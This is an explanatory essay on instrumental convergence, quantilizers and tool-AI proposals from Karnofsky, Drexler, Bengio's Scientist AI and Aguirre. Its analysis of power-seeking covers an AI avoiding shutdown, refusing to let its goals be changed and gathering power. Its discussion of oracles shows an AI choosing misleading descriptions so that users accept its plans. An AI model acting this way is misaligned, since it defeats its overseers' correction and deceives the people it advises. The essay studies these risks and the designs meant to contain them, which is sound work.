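Gallow is willing to assume that a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, has desires and that they are drawn at random from all possible desires. Each complete way the world could turn out gets a score. The expected score is the same for every world, a score is as likely to be a given distance above it as the same distance below, and the scores are independent of one another.

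Under these assumptions, Sia's desires are equally likely to favour either of any two options in a one-off decision. If she can take a pile of money or leave it, there is an even chance that she leaves it, because her desires cover everything about each world, including whether she took the money. Gallow thinks this is the right way to model the real world, since a machine that loves calculating pi might not want to pause its calculations to conquer people.

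He grants three biases:

- **Less left to chance.** Sia is more likely to choose an option with predictable results. An uncertain option averages the scores of several worlds, and averages tend to be moderate, so it is less often the best of three or more options.
- **Keeping her desires.** Suppose Sia will later choose between prizes *a* and *b*, and changing her desires now would make her choose *a*. If she keeps them, she can get the better of two worlds. If she changes them, she gets one particular world. When all three scores come from the same distribution, keeping her desires is best two times out of three.
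- **More choices later.** This is the effect in the hallway. One room is as likely to be worse than shutdown as better, but shutdown is unlikely to beat all three.

He denies that random desires produce a general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or greater intelligence. To separate survival from having more choices later, he imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Most of her possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so a Sia with random desires will probably play.

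The example shows that surviving and having more choices later can require different options, but in this example the safe option is a life with no more choices in the game. Outside such games, survival normally makes later choices possible. Gallow accepts that the same option may serve both in particular decisions. It is hard to work out how often this happens in practice by considering random desires, because it depends on the decisions an AI would actually face.

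Gallow concludes that the three biases at best weakly support Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome. Even if random desires make Sia more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, both may be very unlikely. He also proves that when Sia has $n$ options, she has at least a $1/2^{n-1}$ chance of choosing any given one. With three options, that is at least 25%, which would be alarming if one of them were exterminating humanity. But there are an enormous number of options in the real world, so the guaranteed minimum is practically zero.

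In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, the philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler reject even the claim about keeping goals. They argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that has abandoned a goal no longer has that goal to fail at. A commenter on the paper calls this a debate over words, because the systems to fear are those that want something the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder, and someone like that would presumably refuse a pill that made him a murderer. This reply works for agents that care now about what happens later, and premise 3 is about agents of that kind.

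Nate Sharadin objects to an earlier step in the argument. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and that the existing accounts don't support dangerous convergence. If promoting a goal means making it more probable, for example, we have to say more probable than what, which is the baseline problem again.

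### Power at a price

The philosopher Christian Tarsney partly defends the older view in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility, although he doubts the coherence arguments meant to show that AI will be one. In his model, the agent faces a series of choices and chance events, and each plan gives it a lottery, meaning a probability for every possible outcome. An agent has more power when it can choose from a larger set of lotteries.

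If one position offers all the lotteries of another and some extra ones, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first. "Random" means only that no outcome is favoured in advance, no utility function is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. If the first position's set of lotteries extends beyond the second's in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the first.

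Survival roughly fits this pattern. A surviving agent can usually choose to do nothing, which is all a destroyed agent can do, and it has many other options. Free information also fits, since an agent can always ignore it. The case for money and computing power is less certain, because no resource helps with everything.

Gallow had complained that some definitions make the usefulness of power true but uninteresting. Tarsney answers that his results also imply that an agent may give something up or take risks to gain power. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 0.6 in its current position and 0.9 in a more powerful one, but the move carries a risk $p$ of an outcome worth 0. It will move if $0.9(1-p) > 0.6$, so it accepts any risk below one in three.

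But most real choices open some options and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what random agents will prefer. For example, an agent might face four possible outcomes from either of two positions. In one, it can eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest.

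An agent that is happy with every outcome but one prefers to eliminate the bad one, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers to make that outcome more likely, which gives it 1/2 instead of 1/3. Neither position is more powerful in a sense that would let us predict an agent's choice without knowing something about its goals.

Tarsney thinks the results become more predictive if an AI has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Such power would help an agent achieve nearly any goal, although the agent may still decline to seek it if the attempt would sacrifice too much or if it already expects to do well. He thinks the results may predict relatively little in a world with many powerful actors, where none has a good chance of gaining that much power. Premise 3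 therefore relies on premise 4, the claim that the systems will be capable enough to succeed.

Power in Tarsney's sense also doesn't have to come at anyone's expense. If four friends are ordering a pizza and each would give way to any request from the others, each has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict begins when they want different things and won't give way.

Goertzel's objection that an AI's real goals will not be random applies to the results of Turner and colleagues, Gallow, and Tarsney. Tarsney leaves open the possibility that AI will be predictably uninterested in power. But companies want AI for tasks such as running a business, which need money, time and a system that stays switched on, so these goals may favour gathering resources more often than random ones would. The behaviour of actual AI agents, which a later section examines, is better evidence on this point than any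 count of possible goals.

### Pushing too hard on an imperfect score

A system can also do great harm without seeking power. Goodhart's law is usually stated as a warning that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, gives the example of a machine whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash.

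Suppose human traders choose with equal probability among 1,000 strategies. The least profitable earns $1,000, the next $2,000, and so on up to $999,000 for the second most profitable. The most profitable earns $10 million by crashing the market, which costs other people $100 million. A system's score is its profit, but we care about the profit minus the damage. The table gives the averages, in millions of dollars, when a system picks at random from the most profitable part of the list.

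| Picks from | Profit | Damage | True value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All 1,000 strategies | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| The top half | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| The top 10% | 1.04 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| The top 1% | 1.90 | 10.00 | −8.10 |
| Only the best | 10.00 | 100.00 | −90.00 |

Mild selection improves the true value, because profit is a good guide to it for 999 of the 1,000 strategies. As selection gets stronger, the remaining strategy matters more. Ordinary measurement error is often less serious. If we choose the best of many candidates using a noisy test, the winner will probably be worse than its test score suggests, but usually still better than average. The disaster in the table happens because profit is the least accurate guide for the most profitable strategy.

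All of this can happen even if the machine only recommends the strategy. If a trader asks a program for the most profitable strategy and follows its advice, the result is the same loss of 90 million.

### Quantilizers

Taylor proposed a design, the quantilizer, that stops partway down such a table. It starts from a base distribution, such as the probability that a person would take each available action. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, keeping their relative probabilities. With $q=1$ it imitates the person. As $q$ approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer over the actions the person might take.

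The design comes with a guarantee. Let $H(a)$ be the probability that the person takes action $a$, and $Q(a)$ the probability that the quantilizer does. Together, the actions in the top fraction have a probability of $q$ under ordinary behaviour. To make their probabilities add up to 1, the quantilizer multiplies each by $1/q$. It never chooses the actions below the cut-off, and an action that straddles the cut-off gets a smaller increase. So for every action

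$$Q(a)\le\frac{H(a)}{q}$$

Now let $c(a)$ be the harm an action does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a H(a)\,c(a)=\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_H[c]$$

The expected harm is therefore at most $1/q$ times that of ordinary behaviour. The limit is ten times for a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% of actions, and a hundred times for one that picks from the top 1%. The trading example reaches these limits exactly. The limit holds even if nobody knows in advance which actions are harmful, which is useful because the danger comes from harms that the designers forgot to include in the score. According to MIRI, quantilizing is also the best strategy among those that limit expected harm in this way.

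The bound applies to power-seeking too. If a person would resist being stopped once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ will do so at most once in ten thousand, whatever its goal. The bound also limits how often the quantilizer hands the job to a maximizer, which is an obvious loophole for a system that only has to reach a good enough result.

The guarantee makes sense only if optimization comes in degrees. By Hubinger and colleagues' definition, a quantilizer and a maximizer are both optimizers if they search through actions with an explicit objective. The definition also classifies quantilizers with $q=0.5$ and $q=0.001$ alike, although the permitted harm differs by a factor of 500. Yudkowsky's measure of optimization in bits does distinguish them, since picking from the top fraction $q$ guarantees at least $\log_2(1/q)$ bits relative to ordinary behaviour.

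Difficult tasks weaken the guarantee. If only one ordinary attempt in a billion would produce the vaccine from the previous section, a quantilizer needs a $q$ of about one in a billion to have a good chance of success. The bound then allows up to a billion times the expected harm of an ordinary attempt.

A quantilizer's safety also depends on its base distribution. Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* gives the intuition for trusting that distribution, which is that a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures but shouldn't leave out the mistakes they often make themselves. If people regularly do something harmful that the score rewards, the quantilizer will do it more often than they do. In the trading example, one crash per thousand decisions was enough to make the top 1% much worse than ordinary trading.

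Repeated decisions create another gap. Suppose a disaster requires five particular steps in a row, and a person takes each with a probability of 1%. The person completes the sequence once in ten billion tries. A machine that quantilizes each step separately with $q=0.1$ may take each with a probability of 10%, so it could complete the sequence once in 100,000 tries. The probability would then rise by a factor of 100,000, instead of the factor of ten possible with a single decision. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* addresses this by choosing a whole policy at once and representing the unknown harm as an unknown penalty in the reward function.

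Anyone who can sample ordinary actions can easily build a rough quantilizer by drawing ten and taking the best. No action is then more than ten times as likely as before. But training a capable system that reliably keeps to such a limit is much harder. A reply in a comment thread on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, calls training a quantilizer an open problem, and LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the idea as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

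### Which step needs what

The steps from a goal to catastrophe make different demands on the system, and only some of them need a maximizer.

| Step | What it needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Money or survival would help the system. | A goal | Something can help with a goal even if the system never thinks of getting it. |
| The system avoids shutdown to keep its options open. | A goal and long-range planning | A machine that looks one step ahead has no more reason to enter the hallway than to press the switch. A clumsy planner will still tend to avoid the switch. |
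| The system takes more power whenever the risk is small enough. | A goal, long-range planning and maximization | A system that settles for a good enough result, or dislikes taking power, may decline. |
| The system converts the solar system to check its paperclip count. | A goal, long-range planning and maximization | The gain in certainty is tiny, so only a system that wants the very best result has to pursue it. |
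| A flawed score leads to a disastrous plan. | Strong selection only | A person who follows the top suggestion on a list can cause the same disaster. |

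## What counts as a tool AI

People who propose tool AI mean several different things by "tool". The word can't simply mean "not an optimizer". If a program recommends a trading strategy that crashes the market and a person places the order, most people would call the program a tool, even though it optimizes as strongly as a program that trades by itself. The proposals differ on who chooses the goal, who acts, how long the system persists, and whether it searches for plans internally. They also differ in whether they describe today's software, forecast what AI will become, or recommend what to build.

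### Karnofsky's two steps

Karnofsky defined the tool and the agent as two short lists of instructions, which *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces. Both lists begin the same way. The program uses a data set $D$ to calculate which action would maximize some quantity $P$:

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\ \mathbb{E}[P\mid a,D]$$

The agent then carries out $a^*$. The tool instead reports $a^*$, along with its likely intermediate effects and other actions that score well. Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, was an agent when it spoke its best answer. It would be a tool if it only displayed its top candidate answers with their scores.

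The tool and the agent both contain a maximizing step, but Karnofsky thought it was a mistake to describe the tool as "wanting" anything, because neither of the tool's steps is an instruction to make $P$ large. If that is right, the program has no reason to mislead its user. But if $P$ is a poor measure of what people want, the tool will find the same terrible plan as the agent, and safety depends on somebody noticing that the plan is bad.

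Some critics replied that a program may need to collect data before it can score its options, and that collecting data is itself a way of acting. Karnofsky answered that a tool takes its data as fixed. It might be able to make a small set of safe requests for more, but otherwise it can only recommend that people gather it. As people gain experience in a particular field, they could drop some of their reviews. He treated self-improvement similarly. A tool could take part in a process that improves it for a set number of rounds, then stops and delivers a new tool.

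The definition works only if programmers can separate the calculation from the action. Karnofsky guessed, without much confidence, that intelligence always involves considering possible actions and scoring them before doing anything. The separation is obvious in Google Maps, but a neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands may have no list of scored alternatives to display. If engineers disconnect it from the wheels, it shows a single command with no explanation, which is much less than Karnofsky had in mind. He accepted that some routes to AGI, such as a "black box" copy of a human mind, might rule out a tool mode. Large neural networks are more like that copy than like Google Maps.

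Karnofsky made all three kinds of claim. He described existing software as tools, expected AGI to be a tool by default too, and recommended building tools because he thought they would be much safer. The description was the best supported of the three in 2012, but it doesn't establish the forecast if AGI comes from methods that produce a different kind of software.

### Oracles and the scoring of answers

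A plan for ending human suffering is harder to check than a map. Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* (2012) describes a superintelligent tool that is asked for such a plan and lists killing everyone above curing all diseases. A person would choose the cure if the list described the options that plainly, but Armstrong points out that the real entries would look more like "run this algorithm, fund that laboratory, email this politician". The reader would depend on the tool's summary, so the tool needs a rule for what makes a summary good.

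If the rule is that people must later agree the summary was accurate, a plan that alters their minds until they agree scores very well. The summary rule now plays the role of the agent's utility function, and an error in it could be just as serious. People can't fix this by asking for several summaries and choosing the best, because they don't know what is being summarized. They can check a few in detail, which Armstrong considers better than nothing.

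One commenter suspects that Karnofsky was imagining a more transparent and less powerful system. That seems likely, and if so, Armstrong's objection applies only to plans that people can't understand for themselves. But people would most want a superintelligent adviser for those plans.

Whether the program would mislead users depends on what it scores. Suppose plan A would be worth 100 if carried out, but users would accept an honest description of it only 1% of the time. Plan B would be worth 60, and users would accept an honest description of it 90% of the time. A program that scores plans by their results if carried out ranks A first, and users will probably reject it. A program that scores messages by the results of displaying them gives an honest description of A a score of 1 and an honest description of B a score of 54. A misleading description of A that users would accept 80% of the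 time scores 80, so the program displays that one.

Drexler (2019) makes the same distinction in *Reframing Superintelligence*. Optimizing advice for its results favours manipulating the client, but optimizing it for the results that would follow if the client took a given action need not. He adds that competition may still favour systems with perversely appealing messages. A program that scores plans by what happens once people *start* them falls between these two cases. Armstrong notes that a plan that begins by killing people one by one would score badly, because its users would stop after the first few deaths. The program will therefore give higher scores to plans that nobody interrupts, including harmful ones that people understand too late.

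An oracle is an AI that answers questions, whether or not it has aims. Karnofsky described two versions then under discussion. In one, people try to confine a dangerous agent to a box and question it. In the other, designers give an agent a utility function that makes it value answering helpfully. He said his tool AI was neither, because it has no motivations.

A commenter on Armstrong's essay says the difference is how long the aim lasts. A tool's $P$ matters only for the question at hand, whereas an oracle that values answering questions in general has a reason to influence things beyond that question. For example, Bengio and colleagues observe that an AI that maximized the long-term accuracy of its predictions could benefit from making the world more predictable.

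Another comment describes a theorem prover that is a borderline case. It has a utility function, as an oracle might, and gets more utility the faster it proves a statement. It may write and run any program in a simulated computer, but it returns to its initial state after every problem. Its only information is some axioms, the statement to prove and its own code. Its proposer considered it provably safe. Much of that safety comes from its lack of information about the physical world, and as other commenters replied, an AI becomes more useful for engineering only when people give it more of that information.

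Armstrong thought an oracle was a more sensible design to investigate than a tool. This was a recommendation about research and doesn't imply that he expected companies to build oracles.

### AI services

In Drexler's proposal, an AI service delivers a bounded kind of result. A service can act as well as give advice, for instance by steering a car or playing Go. No single service has to be good at everything. General intelligence belongs to the whole collection, which keeps growing because some services develop new ones.

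His standard example is a translator, which turns one text into another and is then finished. It might use superhuman knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry to translate difficult texts without needing a plan that extends beyond the current text.

Suppose a hospital wants a new service that detects a rare disease in scans. One existing service interprets the request and asks the doctors for clarification. Others suggest designs, train candidates and test them, with help from a model that predicts what people would disapprove of. After the release, further services monitor the product, collect feedback and prepare upgrades. The finished scan reader contains none of these services. Because it doesn't change between upgrades, testers can examine the same version that doctors will use.

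Drexler thinks AI research itself can work this way. It consists of human tasks, so if AI gradually automates all human tasks, it will automate AI research too. Progress can then accelerate without any system that rewrites itself. In 2019 he could already point to programs that searched for better network designs and training methods, although people still had to define the search space.

Drexler sees an extraordinarily weak case for assuming, as many writers on AI safety had, that a system made of rational agents must behave like one larger agent. A single service can trivially meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for rational choice, since a program that acts only once can't make inconsistent choices. A group of rational agents needn't maximize anything, because there is no standard way to add up their utilities. Developers can also give services opposing roles, with one proposing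 a plan and another looking for flaws. A client can consult the critic without involving the proposer, which makes the pair structurally different from a single agent.

These arguments show that a collection of services need not be an agent, but they don't show that it won't become one. People in a company also have different aims and criticize each other's plans, yet the company can pursue profit for decades. Drexler partly agrees, saying that people could combine services into a unified agent, and that the unintended emergence of troublesome agents "must be a real concern", since evolution produced powerful agents from simpler creatures.

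A further problem is that a single service could contain a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that searches for options that score high on an objective of its own. Drexler defines services by what they do and deliberately leaves open how they do it, so his definition doesn't exclude mesa-optimizers. Suppose developers train a delivery planner and measure success by the number of parcels that drivers scan at the right address. The network might learn to search for plans that produce scans. It would pass every test in which scanned parcels are also delivered, but it would recommend paying drivers per scan even when that leads them to scan parcels without delivering them.

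Drexler's general answer to worries about hidden capabilities is that strongly optimizing a system for a bounded task constrains it. If developers reward efficiency as well as quality, training should remove computation that doesn't serve the task. Developers can also restrict the information and resources that a service receives. This is a good answer to the fear that a translation system will secretly pursue plans unrelated to translation. It is a weaker answer for the delivery planner, which has to search to do its job.

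The damage a hidden objective could cause depends largely on how long the service runs and what it has access to. Drexler's definition covers both a translator that starts afresh with every text and a service that runs a supply chain for a year. In the translator, any damage would have to be done one translation at a time, while the supply-chain service would offer far more opportunities.

Drexler explicitly says that his model both describes current AI development and prescribes a way to continue it. He also forecasts that advanced services will arrive before general agents, which will then add little value. The claim about value looks doubtful, since Bengio and colleagues reported in early 2025 that the leading companies were focusing on generalist agents. In Drexler's defence, he was mainly arguing against agents that transform themselves without limit, and companies still sell their agents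 as services and develop them in a separate process.

### Scientist AI

The "Scientist AI" that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 goes further than an AI service, because its designers try to remove goals from the system itself. Its world model generates causal theories to explain a set of observations and assigns each theory a probability. Its inference machine then uses the weighted theories to answer questions of the form "given X, how probable is Y?" It outputs only a probability and keeps no memory between questions.

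Bengio and colleagues think an agent is dangerous only if it combines intelligence, goal-directedness and a range of possible actions, so removing any one of these should prevent most ways of losing control. They try to eliminate goal-directedness and restrict the system's possible actions as a backup. By their standard, a classifier trained to give accurate probabilities has no goal, but it would have a preference if it artificially gave one category double weight.

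Scientific work seems to need more than answers to questions, since someone has to choose the experiments. Under this proposal, a tool AI would suggest the experiments that would reduce uncertainty most, and people would carry them out. If two theories are equally probable, an experiment for which both predict the same result wouldn't help us decide between them, while one for which they predict opposite results would show which is right, a gain of 1 bit. The most informative experiment might be dangerous or unethical, so the suggestions need a separate check.

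#### Claims and facts

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* says that the new system, unlike a language model, learns to estimate whether a statement is true. Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, launched the nonprofit LawZero to develop the idea. The main change to the training data is "contextualization", which turns most text into records of who said what. A web page that praises a medicine enters the data as "this seller wrote that the medicine works". The system then has to estimate whether the medicine does work, which is a separate, unobserved fact.

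For example, suppose the medicine has a 10% chance of working. The seller would certainly praise it if it worked, and would praise it 90% of the time if it didn't, so the web page raises the probability only to 11%. If a clinical trial would succeed 80% of the time with a working medicine and 5% of the time with a useless one, a successful trial then raises the probability from 11% to 66%. A system that imitated the seller would just repeat that the medicine works. A system that weighs the evidence also has to explain why people write that they want to survive or gain power, and its designers hope that it won't pick up those wishes.

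*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in more detail. A Predictor estimates the probabilities. An Explainer generates intermediate statements that might help, such as a proof sketch, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true. Ordinary code, called the scaffold, submits the questions and controls which outputs are released. A guardrail withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would increase the risk of a specified harm by too much. Any agency the full system needs goes into the scaffold, where people can inspect it.

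#### Keeping consequences out of training

The central requirement is "consequence invariance". Developers must not reward or select a Predictor for what happens after people read its predictions. The Predictor may predict those effects, but only the fixed training data may determine how it changes. Developers can add later records of what happened to the data for a new training run. A company would also violate this requirement if it compared several versions in use and kept the one whose answers led to the most renewed subscriptions, even if it had followed the requirement when training each version.

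Some predictions cause what they predict. Suppose a healthy bank would fail if its customers panicked. A published forecast of a 90% chance of failure might start the panic, and a forecast of 2% might keep everyone calm, so both could be accurate. Accuracy alone can't determine which forecast to give, and choosing one means choosing what happens to the bank. The 2025 proposal is to ask about a hypothetical world in which nobody sees the forecast. In the 2026 version, the scaffold uses explicit rules to choose among the self-consistent forecasts, meaning those that would be accurate if published. One such rule is to take the forecast with the lowest predicted harm. Using a rule still means choosing what happens, but people can read the rule.

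#### The guarantee

Bengio and colleagues claimed in 2025 that each consistent question has one correct probability, given the system's data and initial assumptions, and that more computing power would bring the system's answers closer to that probability. They also argued that hidden agendas should be rare in the theories the system accepts, because longer theories start with lower probabilities. Ten extra bits of "agentic instructions" make a theory's starting probability 1,024 times lower, before counting any loss of accuracy.

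The 2026 paper adds a bound on what can go wrong before training reaches the ideal:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous Predictor})\le C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}$$

A Predictor is "dangerous" if using it, even with the guardrail, would increase the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. (The log-odds of an event with probability $p$ are the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$.) The Predictors that random starting values could produce, before any training, can be grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. Training can multiply that share by at most $C_{\text{bad}}$. If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in each group, and training multiplies that share by at most a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous one is at most one in a million.

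The proof is short, because a limit that holds in every group also holds for all the groups together. The result depends almost entirely on the two numbers, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate either directly.

The argument for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In the example given, a mental-health chatbot gradually harms 100 healthy users, with 100 critical moments for each, so its guardrail has to miss the danger 10,000 times. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be $0.01^{10{,}000}$, or $10^{-20{,}000}$.

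The theorem doesn't assume that the errors are independent, so they could share a cause. If a single flaw, such as a tendency to overlook slow manipulation, caused all 10,000 errors, and 1% of Predictors had that flaw, then 1% of Predictors would be dangerous. A mesa-optimizer would be another shared cause. The paper replies that the errors must still form a rare pattern, whatever causes them, and that training contains no signal pointing towards that pattern. This makes deliberate deception less likely, but it doesn't rule out a simple flaw that happens to produce the pattern. Researchers could search for dangerous Predictors at each level of accuracy. The search would refute the claim if it found many, but it couldn't prove the claim even if it found none.

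Answers that are acceptable one at a time can together create too much risk. If each of 500 answers raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01 and the effects accumulated, the probability would rise from 0.1% to about 13%. The paper says developers must check or assume that the guardrail keeps the total risk within the limit. The guarantee does not cover mistakes caused by limited data or computing power, deliberate misuse, interactions between several Predictors, or agents that people build on top of a Predictor.

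#### Progress so far

The published case for the Predictor is still mainly theoretical. The 2026 paper states what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. *LawZero*, a page from the research mentoring programme MATS, offers projects on contextualization and on estimating uncertainty. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero will use to train and evaluate core components at scale. In the same month, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) described agentic extensions as a current research direction, so the group's plans go beyond a system that only predicts.

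The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports a more modest immediate goal, a guardrail that fits onto existing models. The 2025 plan would build it by adapting a current language model and leave training from scratch for later. That order is sensible, but the early version would still imitate people, which the full design should avoid. The guardrail also has to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so it can't remain a small research model for long. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Predictor as one part of a system that also includes independent verification and operational controls.

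Scientist AI is a recommendation, since its supporters don't think that AI is already like this or will become so without a deliberate effort.

### Aguirre's three properties

Some tool proposals limit a combination of abilities. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines AGI as AI with three properties at once: it acts largely on its own (high autonomy), copes with many kinds of task (high generality) and does mental work well (high intelligence). It uses "Tool AI" for systems that don't combine all three and that people can control to a degree that matches the systems' power. Under this definition, a highly intelligent tool could do one kind of work unsupervised, or many kinds with human oversight.

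Aguirre's definition looks similar to the three conditions of Bengio and colleagues, but it divides systems differently. Aguirre makes generality a separate condition and doesn't ask whether a system has goals. A program that searches through billions of chess positions for a winning move can be a Tool AI, because nothing it learns applies outside chess. This avoids having to detect goals inside a network, but somebody has to decide whether a system's autonomy is "high", and the answer may change when a user gives the same model more permissions.

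Aguirre wants governments to track the computing power that companies use to train AI and to run it, and to set hard caps on each. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability, which makes them responsible for harm even if they were careful. Developers of more limited systems would get some protection from it. Rules would become tougher as risks increased. One advantage of caps is that inspectors can measure computation more easily than autonomy, and another is that only a handful of companies make the specialized chips. But computation is an indirect measure of all three properties, so a cap that stops a dangerous agent could also stop a powerful tool.

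He expects companies on their present course to build AGI, possibly within a few years. He recommends building tools instead because he doesn't think they will prevail by default.

### The same machine under different definitions

The table compares the proposals on the four questions. For the Scientist AI it describes the Predictor without the surrounding code.

| Proposal | Who chooses the goal? | Who acts? | How long does it persist? | Does it search for plans? | Kind of claim |
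|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's tool | The user | The user | For one calculation | Yes | Description, forecast and recommendation |
| Oracle | The user asks the question, but the oracle may have its own aims | The user | Its aims may outlast the question | It may | Recommendation |
| Drexler's AI service | The client | The client or the service | Usually for one bounded task | It may | Description, forecast and recommendation |
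| Scientist AI | Nobody gives it a goal in the world; people choose the questions | People or separate code | For one question | It looks for explanations | Recommendation |
| Aguirre's Tool AI | People | People, or the system within limits | No fixed limit | It may | Recommendation |

A self-driving car shows how much the definitions differ. The passenger chooses the destination, and the car plans the journey, steers, and stops when it arrives. Under Karnofsky's definition, the car is an agent because it carries out the actions it selects. Drexler counts driving as a service and imagines a car that steers with the help of superhuman predictions of what people would approve of. Bengio and colleagues class such a car as a narrow agent, which might be safe if its abilities and its access to the world remain limited. Aguirre would allow it because, although highly autonomous, it can only drive.

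Suppose the manufacturer replaces the driving software with a general model that can also negotiate repairs, order parts and answer the passenger's email. The passenger's trip doesn't change. Karnofsky would still classify the car the same way, and Drexler could still describe each job as a service. But by Aguirre's definition the car is closer to the forbidden combination, and Bengio and colleagues could no longer cite its narrowness as a reason to think it safe.

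## Whether tools stay tools

The manufacturer in that example has an obvious motive, since a car that orders its own spare parts is more useful than one that only drives. If such motives are common, people may set out to build tools and end up with agents. In 2012 Karnofsky thought the tool should be our default picture of AGI. His critics have argued that a sufficiently capable tool will become an agent or part of one, or will be just as dangerous even if it doesn't.

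### Plans that people can't check

Karnofsky had pictured a program that predicts and scores the outcome of every possible action, then reports the best one. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), Yudkowsky objects that even Google Maps doesn't examine every route. A plan with 20 steps and ten options at each step has $10^{20}$ versions, and a computer that scored a billion of them per second would need about 3,000 years. Planning programs therefore take shortcuts. Yudkowsky mentions one, weighted A* search, which guarantees only that its route is at most a fixed multiple of the shortest route's length, such as 1.5 times. The route it reports depends on the shortcut as well as on the scores.

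Yudkowsky's other example is the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can check a solution move by move, but it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves every position in at most 20. People did this by studying the cube's structure and writing new software. A tool that found better plans than we can would have to do similar research, so he expects it to resemble an agent much more on the inside than on the outside.

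The user might then ask why the plan is good. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could support its advice only with billions of possible move sequences. A more advanced program might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could confirm that the protein would fold as predicted. After a dozen such answers, the designers might require plans to be understandable. The program would then have to predict what its users will think, which can also go wrong. In an example that Yudkowsky takes from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports that death is certain, and the patient despairs and dies, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

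Karnofsky proposed a procedure in the comments on Yudkowsky's reply. He based it on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent, and assumed that someone had found an efficient approximation of it. The program would calculate the best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects, but would contain no code for carrying out the policy. People would examine the policy, adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and then carry it out by other means. They would automate more only after many rounds had gone well. He thought such experiments would be safer than trying to prove in advance that a system was Friendly.

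Yudkowsky replied that AIXI can't serve this purpose, because it only predicts its own sensory data and nobody knows what its internal models refer to. He also thought that describing a plan's effects requires knowing which effects people care about. For example, a plan to free up computer storage might overwrite everyone's music collection. A program with no information about the value of music might omit this from its description, and one that listed every consequence would never finish. Karnofsky granted that these problems sounded hard but said that ordinary software keeps solving them. He couldn't follow Google Maps' raw calculations, but the map on the screen shows him what he needs to know.

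Large neural networks have weakened this reply, since nobody designs their internal calculations for people to read. But people can often test an answer without following the reasoning behind it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, while checking 83 × 97 takes a moment. Similarly, a laboratory can make the protein and see what it does. Testing works when a failure does little harm and shows quickly. A plan for governing a country doesn't meet these conditions, because it can only be tested on a real country.

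Drexler would make the plans smaller. He argues that high-level design work consists of distinct subtasks that aren't agent-like, and that human oversight adds value rather than hindering the work. An engineer who can't assess a whole power station may well be able to assess a pump. This approach helps less when the danger comes from how the parts interact. Some work is also hard to divide. For instance, someone judging whether a long essay is coherent has to keep the whole essay in mind.

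### Why agents might win

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that people would replace even a working tool with an agent, because agents are worth more to their owners and learn better.

The commercial argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule about speeding up one part of a process. If people account for a share $h$ of the time a process takes, and AI makes the remainder $s$ times faster, then

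$$\text{overall speed-up}=\frac{1}{h+(1-h)/s}$$

Suppose a decision takes an hour of calculation and an hour of human review. If AI does the calculation ten times faster, the total falls from 120 minutes to 66, which is only 1.8 times faster. However fast the AI becomes, the process can't run more than twice as fast with the human review. Without the review, it would take six minutes. The speedup from removing people therefore grows as the AI improves, and a company might accept an AI that is worse than its staff in other respects.

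People can also make the results worse. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which human players use chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters did well by choosing among the program's suggestions. By around 2007, wins increasingly came from human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

A less familiar argument is that a system that chooses its own data can learn from far less of it than one that has to learn from whatever people give it. Suppose engineers want to know, to within one degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a material cracks. If they are given results at random temperatures, they will need on the order of a thousand. If they can choose each temperature, they can test the midpoint of the remaining range every time and finish in ten tests.

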